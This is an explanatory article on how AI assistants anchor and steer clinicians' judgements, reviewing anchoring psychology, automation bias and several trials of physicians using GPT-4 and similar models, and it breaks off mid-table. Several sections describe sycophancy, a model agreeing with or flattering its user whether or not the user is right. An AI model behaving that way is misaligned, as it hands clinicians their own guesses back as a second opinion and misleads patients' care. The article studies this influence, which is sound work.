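# How AI assistants anchor and steer clinicians' decisions

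## What does it mean for an AI assistant to anchor or steer a clinician?

Physicians, nurse practitioners and other clinicians now consult AI assistants about their patients. These programs answer questions in ordinary language, and their answers can change what a clinician concludes. The answers can also change depending on how the clinician words the question. Researchers study this two-way influence mostly in experiments where physicians work through written or simulated cases with and without an assistant's advice. The practical worry is that this influence will spread wrong diagnoses as well as correct ones.

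These assistants run on language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. They answer a question by producing text a fragment at a time. After this initial training, developers train the model further to make it useful. In preference tuning, human raters (or a second model built to predict their ratings) compare candidate answers, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Raters may prefer an answer because it is correct, sounds confident or agrees with them. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot use general-purpose models, which their developers trained and tuned for all kinds of users and tasks. Medicine-specific tuning is further training for clinical use, which may target the model's medical knowledge, its behaviour towards clinicians, or both.

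### A consultation about breathlessness

In an invented case, a 61-year-old man comes to a clinic after ten days of worsening breathlessness. He had a heart attack four years ago, his ankles are a little swollen, and he had a knee replacement three weeks ago. His physician thinks he may have heart failure, meaning his heart is pumping too weakly, or a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that has travelled from his leg to his lungs. An embolism can kill quickly and needs quite different treatment. She types a summary into an AI assistant, which replies within seconds that he has heart failure and that she should start a diuretic (a drug that clears excess fluid) and order an ultrasound of his heart. The reply is fluent and matches one of her two suspicions, but it contains nothing about a clot. She prescribes the diuretic, books the ultrasound and never orders a scan of his lungs.

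The clinician's differential diagnosis, the ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings, had two entries before the assistant's reply and one after it. This change is an example of steering, which means shifting a clinician's conclusion towards the assistant's, for better or worse. If the man has heart failure and no clot, the reply still steered her, but it also spared him a needless scan.

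Anchoring is a narrower idea. It is the influence that a value or diagnosis seen early has on a later judgement, beyond what it deserves as evidence. A competent colleague's opinion is evidence, and a physician should give it some weight, so a change in her judgement doesn't by itself show anchoring. One way to detect the extra influence is to vary when she reads the assistant's reply. If the reply changes her judgement a lot when she reads it first, but hardly at all when she reads it after writing down her own differential, the timing must account for the difference, because the reply is the same in both cases.

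Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. It can lead the clinician to make an error of commission, such as treating the man's heart when it is fine because the reply recommended treatment, or an error of omission, such as not ordering a lung scan when he has a clot because the reply didn't mention one. Omissions are harder to catch, since every sentence on the screen may be defensible. Anchoring and automation bias often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A careful physician could check each line of the reply against a guideline and still be anchored, rating the clot as less likely than she should, while a tired one could paste the plan into the record without forming a view for an anchor to distort.

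Sycophancy, by contrast, is a tendency of the model to agree with or flatter its user whether or not the user is right. The case so far doesn't involve sycophancy, because the physician typed only findings. Had she written "I'm fairly sure this is heart failure, do you agree?", a sycophantic model would have agreed, and she would have read her own guess back as if it were a second opinion. Her words can also influence the reply in a less social way, called content steering, when the assistant adopts a diagnosis or next step that she supplied and that it would not have produced alone.

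Clinicians made such errors long before they had AI assistants. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI support affects physicians' diagnoses, lists anchoring among the typical errors of unassisted reasoning. Another is premature closure, which means ending the search for causes once one seems to fit, as the breathless man's physician did. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* (Hunton, The and Ilgen, 2026) examines what a chat assistant adds to this problem. Older decision aids gave a fixed output such as a risk score. A language model can answer the same question differently on two attempts, its answer depends on how the clinician framed the case, and it usually comes in confident prose however uncertain the model is. The exchange is also private, whereas a colleague in the corridor might have asked about the knee operation.

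Hunton and colleagues suggest that a confident reply can make a clinician feel that a question is settled when there is still as much uncertainty about the patient as before. Unease normally makes clinicians "perk up" and look again, and a fluent answer may dull that unease. They base this on earlier research into how clinicians handle uncertainty and did not test it in an experiment of their own, but it could plausibly explain why the physician stopped considering the second cause.

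### The assistants clinicians use in 2026

Clinicians use medical search tools, assistants that transcribe the visit, and general chatbots like the one in the invented case. *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine* (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot of a general chatbot with hospital clinicians at the Mayo Clinic. Eighteen of the 20 who answered the first survey used it, at a median of two prompts per workday. They used it early on for clinical reasoning and administration, and later more for documentation, summaries and research. The numbers are tiny, and the hospital supplied the tool. Many clinicians do not wait for their hospital to supply one. Hunton and colleagues describe regular use of consumer chatbots on personal devices, outside any institution's oversight, which they call "shadow AI".

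Medical search tools retrieve material from a chosen library of journals and guidelines, and a language model composes an answer from it. OpenEvidence, free to verified US clinicians, is the most popular. The newest peer-reviewed figures on it appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* on 15 October 2026. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reported that OpenEvidence's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of physicians' queries. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reported that treatment and management made up 33.1% of their queries and diagnosis 13.9%. How AI steers care plans therefore deserves at least as much attention as how it steers diagnoses.

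In the same data, about 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics, and 73% of anesthesiologists' queries fell outside anesthesiology. Looking up unfamiliar topics is a sensible use of a reference tool, but it means that clinicians often consult it where they are least equipped to notice a wrong answer. Three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data, and a language model sorted the queries into categories, so the findings call for some caution. The figures are also American. OpenEvidence, which is funded by advertising, withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom this year, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026).

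*Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), a smaller survey, covered staff who care for inpatients at a large US teaching hospital in August and September 2025. Of 54 respondents, 36 used AI in clinical work, with 28 naming OpenEvidence and four naming ChatGPT. Each person could name only one platform, so the survey probably missed some occasional use of general chatbots. Thirty-one of the 36 users had the assistant generate differential diagnoses, and 26 used it to confirm a diagnosis they already suspected, where sycophancy would do damage. Most of these users did these things in fewer than a quarter of relevant situations.

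It is unclear whether medical search tools are less sycophantic than general-purpose chatbots. Ida Sim, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, says in *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (Ruprecht, 2026) that medical chatbots are less prone to sycophancy, but the article gives no measurement to support her claim. A medical search tool may also be a general-purpose model with retrieval added and its preference tuning unchanged.

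Listening assistants transcribe the conversation between clinician and patient, and most also draft the visit note. Doximity, a professional network with its own AI tool, surveyed 3,151 of its physician members between November 2025 and January 2026, and 29% used voice-based documentation, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. Hunton and colleagues observe that these products increasingly recommend tests and treatments as well. Physicians receive these recommendations without having to summarise the case or decide to ask, and Hunton and colleagues worry that this cuts short the thinking that typing a question would have required.

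The best recent figures for the whole profession come from an American Medical Association (AMA) survey of 1,692 US physicians in January and early February 2026. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who answered the question on use had brought at least one AI application into their practice, and a further 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered. Together, these groups make up the 81% that the report labels "awareness or use" but an AMA press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, presents as use. The most common application was summarising research and standards of care (39%). Only 17% reported using AI for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. These categories can overlap, though, since a physician who asks for a summary of the standard of care for breathlessness after surgery may well change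 her diagnosis after reading it.

### How experiments detect influence

Testing a model on its own cannot show how it affects a clinician's decisions. Sánchez bases his review on this premise and excludes studies that measured only an algorithm's performance on stored test cases. Studying influence requires clinicians and cases with known answers. Researchers mostly use vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for real patients. With a vignette, a hundred physicians can judge the same patient, which no clinic can arrange. Vignettes are less realistic than practice because someone has already selected the relevant facts and no patient is harmed if the physician is wrong.

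The most direct way to measure anchoring is to give some physicians advice that contains a known mistake and count how many repeat it. The size of the measured effect depends on the comparison group. Suppose 60 of 100 physicians solve a case unaided, 80 of 100 solve it with correct advice, and 45 of 100 solve it with wrong advice. A study that compares correct with wrong advice will find a gap of 35 points, but wrong advice lowered the result by only 15 points compared with no advice. The other 20 points are the benefit of correct advice. Sánchez rates a result as only a "signal" when a trial lacks the comparator that its inference needs. Studies with planted errors also can't show how much harm to expect in practice, because the researchers decide how often the advice is wrong.

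Another method records each clinician's answer before and after they see the advice. Each clinician serves as their own comparison, and researchers can count switches from right to wrong separately from switches from wrong to right. People sometimes change an answer merely because someone asks twice, so a careful study includes a group that reconsiders without advice. The procedure is also a clinician-first workflow, in which clinicians record their own opinion before they see the assistant's. A physician who has already written "possible clot" can compare the assistant's reply with that opinion. The result may therefore understate the assistant's influence in an AI-first workflow, where clinicians see its opinion before recording their own.

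The remaining method is to have the assistant generate suggestions in every case but show them to the physician in only half. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used this design with 13 Spanish family physicians, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients built from 40 deliberately difficult vignettes. The assistant was a commercial product running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 2024 OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. It retrieved information from more than 1,000 clinical guidelines, and the models had no further tuning. During each consultation, it transcribed the conversation and kept updating a differential diagnosis. The physician could see this list in about half of the consultations.

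### Excess agreement

The hidden list matters because physicians and assistants can make the same mistake independently. Suppose an assistant gets a case wrong, and 50 of 100 physicians who see its answer give the same wrong diagnosis. If 30 of 100 comparable physicians give that diagnosis without seeing the answer, about 30 of the first group would probably have given it anyway. Excess agreement is how much more often clinicians give the assistant's wrong answer when they see it than when it is hidden from them. Here it is 20 percentage points. If the advice put nobody off the wrong answer, it misled 20 of the 70 physicians who would otherwise have avoided the error, or about 29%. Because excess agreement is a net figure for the group, it cannot identify which of the 50 physicians the assistant moved.

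In the Spanish study, when the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with the list visible and 38.8% with the list hidden, after statistical adjustment. The difference is 17 points, so more than two-thirds of the matches that looked like deference would be expected even if physicians hadn't seen the list. That difference is itself uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.89 to 5.19, where 1 means no effect. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a slight reduction in shared errors to a large increase. The assistant's manufacturer, Medsys AI, is one of the affiliations listed on the paper.

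Part of the high baseline must come from the choice of hard cases, whose features can mislead both a person and a model. Some of the agreement when the list was hidden may also come from the physician's influence on the assistant, which worked only from the conversation. For example, a physician who asks only about the heart produces a transcript about the heart. When the list was visible, the display also proposed questions to ask, which could shape the conversation and, in turn, the assistant's next suggestions. So although the researchers assigned cases at random, the consultations in which the assistant went wrong are not strictly comparable between the two halves of the study.

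Excess agreement measures only the harmful side of steering. In the same experiment, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three answers more often when they could see the list (74.6% against 62.3%). The measure also mostly detects errors of commission, because it is based on wrong answers that the clinician and assistant share. To detect omissions, researchers have to track the correct diagnosis that the assistant left out. In the breathlessness case, they would compare how many physicians list a clot with and without the assistant's reply.

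## How does an early suggestion change an expert's judgement?

Excess agreement measures how often physicians adopt an assistant's wrong answer because of its influence, but it doesn't explain why a physician who had already thought of a clot would drop the idea after reading the words "heart failure". Psychologists have studied the influence of early suggestions since the 1970s, mostly with numbers, and they still disagree about its cause. The cause matters for medicine because a conscientious physician is at little risk if anchoring comes from a lack of effort, but may be as susceptible as anyone if it comes from the way memory works.

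### Stopping too soon

The oldest explanation is that people start from an initial value and don't adjust it far enough. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), participants watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

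People can also anchor on a value they calculated themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate a product. Students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so a larger partial result led to a larger guess.

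Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich argued that adjustment happens mainly in this second kind of situation. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), they asked participants to describe their thinking, and participants mentioned adjusting only when they had supplied the starting value themselves. A physician adjusts from her own starting value when she recalls the usual dose of a drug and lowers it for a patient with failing kidneys. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), they compared people's estimates with the true answers and confirmed that such adjustments tend to fall short.

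*The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (Simmons et al., 2010) describes how an early suggestion could change a judgement. A person keeps adjusting her estimate from a starting point until she reaches a value she finds plausible, so she usually stops at the plausible value nearest to where she started. For example, a physician who would accept any figure between 10% and 30% as the chance of a clot would stop near 30% if she started from 60%, and near 10% if she started from 2%.

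If people stop adjusting too soon because they can't be bothered to continue, then payment, warnings and freedom from distraction should all reduce anchoring. The evidence that they do is poor, and much weaker than the evidence for anchoring itself. Simmons and colleagues argue that payment can have a hidden effect when someone else supplies the anchor, because people who don't know whether the truth lies above or below it may work harder and still move in the wrong direction. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two attempts to repeat experiments that Epley and Gilovich published in 2006. Kroworsch and colleagues (2021) found evidence that warnings don't change how far people adjust. Röseler and colleagues (2024) found robust anchoring, but warnings, mental load and a liking for hard thinking made no difference to its size.

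A newer explanation proposed for anchoring is that people avoid adjustments that feel extreme. In one experiment in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), participants adjusted less if they had first considered whether the outcome would fall within a small distance of the anchor. A physician who reads that the risk of a clot is 5% might likewise find it sensible to raise the estimate to 8% but extreme to raise it to 30%, even if her own findings support 30%.

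### Recalling what fits

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler explain anchoring through memory instead. To decide whether the risk of a clot is above or below 5%, a physician has to briefly imagine that it is 5%, which brings to mind reasons why it might be. Those reasons are still on her mind when she gives her own estimate. Psychologists call this selective accessibility. The explanation also extends to a named diagnosis. After reading "heart failure", the physician in the breathlessness case would think more readily of the old heart attack and the swollen ankles than of the knee operation.

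If the selective accessibility account is right, deliberately thinking of contrary evidence should weaken an anchor. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Mussweiler and colleagues in which this happened. But the account doesn't easily explain the multiplication experiment, because the students had no facts about the product to recall. Simmons and colleagues conclude that adjustment and selective recall are complementary, which seems right for medicine too. A risk score gives a physician a figure to adjust, while a named disease mainly affects which findings she thinks of.

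A suggested diagnosis also gives a clinician a hypothesis to defend. In *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, Martínez and Martínez (2026) argue that researchers often confuse anchoring with confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for a belief one already holds. They discuss an experiment in which Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues found that a patient's own suggested diagnosis influenced physicians. Martínez and Martínez accept the finding but point out that nobody recorded what the physicians suspected before they heard the suggestion, so it might have shifted their first impression or given them a theory that they then tried to confirm.

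A proposed experiment would separate anchoring from confirmation bias. Some physicians would receive a meaningless cue, such as "you are the 47th patient today", and others a suggested diagnosis. Within each group, half would write down their hypotheses before the cue and half after it. Researchers would also record which tests the physicians ordered. A physician who orders tests that could support the suggested disease, and none that could rule out other diagnoses, is showing confirmation bias. An AI assistant's diagnosis is always a meaningful cue, so its influence on a clinician probably combines both processes, and researchers can't separate them from her final answer alone.

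### Ending the search

Premature closure means ending the search for a diagnosis too early. Physicians typically form their first hypotheses within seconds of meeting a patient, and a physician who is confident in her first hypothesis would be expected to ask fewer questions and change her mind less often. Kourtidis and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with family physicians in England. The suggestions in these experiments were fixed lists of possible diagnoses that the researchers presented as the output of a decision aid, so no language model was involved.

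The researchers hoped the lists would make physicians doubt their first idea. In the first experiment, 194 physicians each judged two vignettes and saw a list of suggestions in one of them. They changed their initial diagnosis in 50% of cases with the list and 47% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, 248 physicians could request up to seven further facts about each patient, designed to favour no diagnosis. Physicians who had seen the list rated these neutral facts as slightly more supportive of their own diagnosis, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

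The researchers suspected that physicians were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and feeling reassured when they found it. For the third experiment, they recruited new physicians and removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. Among physicians whose first guess was that diagnosis, 18.9% changed their minds, compared with 9.4% when the list had included it. This fits the idea that physicians stop considering alternatives once they see their own guess on the list. However, 18.0% changed their minds with no list at all, so the shortened list didn't make physicians noticeably more likely to reconsider than usual. The comparison between the full and shortened lists is also imperfect, because the first group saw the full list with their second vignette, while the new recruits judged only one vignette.

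Physicians' initial confidence predicted their decisions much more consistently than the lists did. In the second experiment, each extra point of confidence on a ten-point scale was associated with about 8% fewer requests for information and about a third lower odds of changing the diagnosis. These are correlations, since the experiment didn't assign confidence levels, and some of the confident physicians may have had good reason to be. They still suggest that early advice could do harm by agreeing with a physician as well as by contradicting her.

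An early list of suggestions can also lead physicians to consider more possibilities. Kourtidis and colleagues report that in three earlier studies from the same research group, physicians diagnosed more accurately when they saw suggestions at the start of a case. In one of these studies, which used actors as patients, unaided physicians mostly recorded observations related to their final diagnosis, while aided physicians recorded others too. The effect may therefore depend on whether the suggestions bring up something new, which the reply in the breathlessness case did not.

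### Heart failure in the triage note

Something similar to the breathlessness case happens in emergency departments without AI. A triage nurse records the reason for a patient's visit before a physician sees them. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to 104 US Department of Veterans Affairs facilities between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had already been diagnosed with heart failure and came in short of breath. In 4.1% of the visits, the nurse's note mentioned heart failure, for example as "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). The researchers checked whether physicians tested for a pulmonary embolism with a blood test, a chest scan or an ultrasound of the legs.

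They adjusted for differences between the patients and compared visits to the same physician. The results were:

| Outcome | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Physician tested for an embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time from arrival to that test | 90.4 minutes | 74.9 minutes |
| Physician ordered a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism found in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
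| Embolism found within 30 days, including those above | 1.2% | 1.1% |

When heart failure was mentioned, physicians thus tested for a clot about a third less often. The last row is central because if patients with the label had clots as often as the others, the label contained no information about clots, and physicians had no good reason to test these patients less. The rise in tests for heart failure also resembles the one-sided testing that Martínez and Martínez treat as a sign of confirmation bias.

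The evidence for reduced testing is strong (the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 3.5 to 5.7 percentage points), but the evidence for delayed diagnosis is much weaker. Among patients whose note mentioned heart failure, physicians found 2 of 43 embolisms during the visit, compared with 231 of 1,081 among the rest. At the second group's rate, they would have found about nine of the 43, so the apparent delay is based on a difference of about seven patients. It is also uncertain because some clots in the 30-day count may have formed after the visit.

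Nurses wrote these labels more often for patients with more severe heart failure and fewer signs of a clot. Only 13.7% of patients with the label had a heart rate above 100, for example, compared with 21.2% of the others. Ly and colleagues adjusted for heart rate and several other risk factors, but the records lacked some that physicians use, such as coughing up blood. They also can't rule out that patients blamed their heart when speaking to both the nurse and the physician, and that the physician responded to the patient rather than the note. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to critics, Ly and Song agree that earlier research mostly concerned numerical anchors and that controlled experiments on diagnostic labels would be useful.

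Even so, the study is valuable because it records what physicians did with real patients. They could have found the heart failure in the medical record anyway, but they tested differently when the triage note briefly mentioned it.

### Two ways to measure the pull

Researchers who work with numbers can express influence as a fraction. The anchoring index compares groups that saw different anchors:

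anchoring index = (high-anchor group's estimate − low-anchor group's estimate) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose one group of physicians sees a 10% risk of a clot and another sees 50%. The first group then estimates the risk at 18% and the second at 34%. Their estimates differ by 16 points and the anchors by 40, so the index is 16/40, or 0.4. An index of 0 would mean the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 would mean the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The wheel-of-fortune result gives an index of 20/55, or about 0.36.

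The weight of advice follows one person from a first estimate to a second:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A physician who puts the risk at 10%, reads advice of 40% and moves to 22% has covered 12 of the 30 points between her first estimate and the advice. Her weight of advice is 12/30, again 0.4. Ignoring the advice scores 0, and adopting it outright scores 1. The measure becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice, because a one-point change can then produce a large score, and it is undefined when the two are equal.

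The two results of 0.4 have different meanings. The weight of advice requires a first estimate, so researchers can't use it when a physician reads the advice before forming her own view. They can use the anchoring index in that case, but it describes a group and doesn't measure how far any one member moved. Neither measure works directly on a named diagnosis, so studies of diagnosis often count switched or shared answers instead.

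### When following advice is rational

Neither fraction measures error, because an assistant's answer, like a colleague's, usually contains some information that can justify a shift toward it. When the anchor comes from a wheel of fortune, any index above zero is a mistake, because the number contains no information.

Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for how much new evidence should change a judgement. It multiplies the odds a person gave a hypothesis before the evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* defines anchoring relative to this rule, as leaving the final probability too close to a starting value.

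Suppose the physician in the breathlessness case puts the chance of a clot at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that the assistant omits a clot from its suggestions for 20% of similar patients who have one and 80% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio of an omission is then 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, so the omission should lower her odds to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%. If she lowers her estimate to 6%, the assistant has steered her a long way without her making any error of reasoning, but an estimate of 1% would give the omission too much weight.

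This calculation is only valid if the reply adds something to what she already knows. The assistant had only her summary, so if she left out the knee operation, her omission is part of the reason the reply didn't mention a clot. Treating that reply as a fresh opinion would count the same evidence twice. Suppose that, given summaries like hers, the assistant fails to mention a clot for 80% of patients who have one and 90% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.89, and her estimate should fall only from 20% to 18%.

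Numerical advice has a similar benchmark. If the physician and the assistant both estimate a risk without systematic bias, and their errors are independent, the best weight to put on the advice is the physician's error variance divided by the sum of both error variances. The ideal weight is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, if her typical error is twice the assistant's, and 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, if it is half. A physician who gives the advice a weight of 0.4 therefore relies on it too little in the first case and too much in the second.

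Physicians' unaided estimates can be so inaccurate that moving only partway toward good advice leaves a large error. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* surveyed 414 family physicians in Istanbul. Before any test result, their median estimate of the chance of breast cancer in the case they read was 10%, whereas the evidence supported 0.2%. If a physician who estimated 10% were told the correct figure and moved 40% of the way toward it, the new estimate would be about 6%, still thirty times too high. Martínez and Martínez note that a well-founded base rate can be a useful anchor because it makes clinicians use information they tend to neglect.

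Deference becomes bias when a clinician changes her judgement more than the assistant's reliability in that kind of case justifies, given what she already knew. It is also bias when her conclusion depends on something other than evidence, such as the order she reads the opinions in or how confident the prose sounds. A bad outcome alone doesn't prove bias. If a physician is right in 70% of cases, the assistant is right in 90%, and she can't tell which of its answers are wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time, even though she will make some errors she would have avoided alone.

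### Does expertise protect?

The effect of an early suggestion depends largely on whether the clinician can tell when it is wrong, and an expert should be better at this. Her own estimates are more accurate than a novice's, so by the weighting formula she should change them less. Sánchez says experts store knowledge as "illness scripts", patterns that link a disease's risk factors, mechanism and signs. A lung specialist with a script for clots after surgery would probably notice at once that the reply about the breathless man had left something out. Sánchez also reports that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and an expert has fewer gaps for a wrong suggestion to fill.

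The quick recognition that makes a clinician an expert can also make her more likely to accept a suggestion. If the reply fits a familiar script, it may feel right before she has checked it. The physicians in the experiments by Kourtidis and colleagues had practised for more than ten years on average, and the confident ones still searched less. Training in probability isn't a reliable defence either. *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability* tested 55 physicians in specialist training at the University of Calgary with referral letters, some containing a high or low anchor. Most of the physicians had studied Bayesian reasoning, but the paper concluded that they still relied on mental shortcuts.

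Time pressure makes independent checking harder. Sánchez notes that working memory holds about four chunks of information, which limits how many diagnoses a physician can weigh at once. Three suggestions from an assistant could take up most of that capacity. An expert in a hurry may then compare the suggestions with one another without thinking of other diagnoses.

A physician will also be tempted to check an assistant's advice less carefully after it has given 20 correct replies. Some relaxation is reasonable because the run is evidence of reliability, but it is weaker evidence than it feels. An assistant that is wrong in one case out of ten, with independent errors, will still give 20 correct replies in a row about 12% of the time. The run may also consist mostly of common problems, whereas the physician most needs to check the advice in an unusual case. And if she checks less, she discovers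 fewer errors, so the assistant's record looks better to her than it is. In experiments, specialists do follow wrong advice, including radiologists who read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI.

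## How far do physicians follow correct and incorrect AI suggestions?

Physicians also fail to use good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), they did hardly any better with a language model than without it. Sánchez considers this trial the most rigorous test of a language model in open-ended diagnosis. In late 2023, 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All of them could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

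For each vignette, the physicians named three possible diagnoses and the findings for and against each. They then chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored every part. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same vignettes without a physician, its median score was 92%.

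The comparison isn't quite fair to the 25 physicians who used GPT-4, and it may not show that they ignored good advice. The researchers refined their prompt in advance and included the vignette and all the questions. The physicians wrote their own prompts, and 16 of them had never used a language model or had used one less than once a month. The replies they received may therefore have been worse than the ones that scored 92%. The model's result is also uncertain because it comes from three attempts at six cases, and its lead over physicians without GPT-4 could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

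Sánchez lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed, including poor prompting, physicians anchoring on their own first ideas, and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted those ideas. The trial tested none of these. If physicians do anchor on their own first ideas, anchoring can lead them to reject an assistant's suggestions as well as accept them. For example, a physician who has settled on heart failure may discount a reply that mentions a clot.

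Another possible explanation is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found this tendency and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Goh and colleagues didn't measure trust, so their trial can't show whether algorithm aversion contributed.

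### Why did assistance help with management?

The same research group got a better result when it asked physicians what to do for a patient. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial of 92 physicians from November 2023 to April 2024. The physicians received information about five cases in stages and couldn't change earlier answers. The questions often had no single right answer. For example, the best response to a lung nodule found by chance depends on whether the patient is likely to return for another scan and would accept an invasive test.

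Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the preprint of the trial, that the scoring scheme gave points for every answer an expert panel found reasonable, so there was no pass mark and these low scores don't mean that everyone failed.

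The assisted group in the trial gained 12.1 points on diagnostic questions and 6.1 points on management decisions, which contradicts the conclusion that language models help physicians with management but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, suggests that the two trials' results could differ because of the tasks, the information available, the scoring or the way physicians used the model.

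Scoring probably explains some of the difference. The management trial gave credit for correct points and did not penalise wrong ones, which favours long answers. Adjusting for answer length reduced the benefit from 6.5 to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may overcorrect, since an assistant can help by reminding physicians of points worth mentioning. Assisted physicians also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The benefit was 5.4 points after adjusting for time, but the trial had no group that paused to reconsider without a model, so it can't fully separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the extra thought.

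A third trial, in Pakistan, found a much larger benefit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports results for 58 physicians who worked on up to six diagnostic vignettes between December 2024 and May 2025. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore that led the trial, the model was GPT-4o, and all the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The three trials compare as follows:

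| Trial and model | Usual sources only | With the model | Adjusted benefit of access | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 2 points | 92% |
| US management, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 6.5 points | 43.7% |
| Pakistan diagnosis, GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | 27.5 points | 11.5 points above assisted physicians |

(The scores in the first row are medians and the others are means.)

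In the US diagnosis trial, the model led unassisted physicians by an adjusted 16 points, and assisted physicians made up 2 of those points, or about an eighth. On the same adjusted basis, they made up 6.5 of 7.3 points in the management trial, or about nine-tenths, and 27.5 of 39 points in Pakistan, or about seven-tenths. These fractions are rough because each divides one uncertain number by another. In the management trial, the model may not have had a real lead, since the interval for it includes zero (−0.7 to 15.4).

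How often physicians agree with the AI doesn't prove that they copied it or were stubborn. LUMS reports that physicians outperformed the AI in 31% of cases in the Pakistani trial. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, says these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's circumstances that the AI seemed to have missed. Physicians who followed the AI every time would have lost points on these cases.

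### Planted errors

None of these trials controlled whether the advice was right, so Qazi's group ran another trial in which it inserted mistakes into the advice. The trial aimed to measure automation bias among physicians who use ChatGPT-4o (protocol: Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025, *Trust or Verify?*). The results are in the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

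Forty-four physicians took part between June and August 2025, all with 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

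The scoring resembled that of the US diagnosis trial. According to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the plan that the researchers filed before the trial, physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the evidence they cited, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. Three physicians who didn't know the groups graded the answers. The preprint gives these results:

| Outcome | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
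|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

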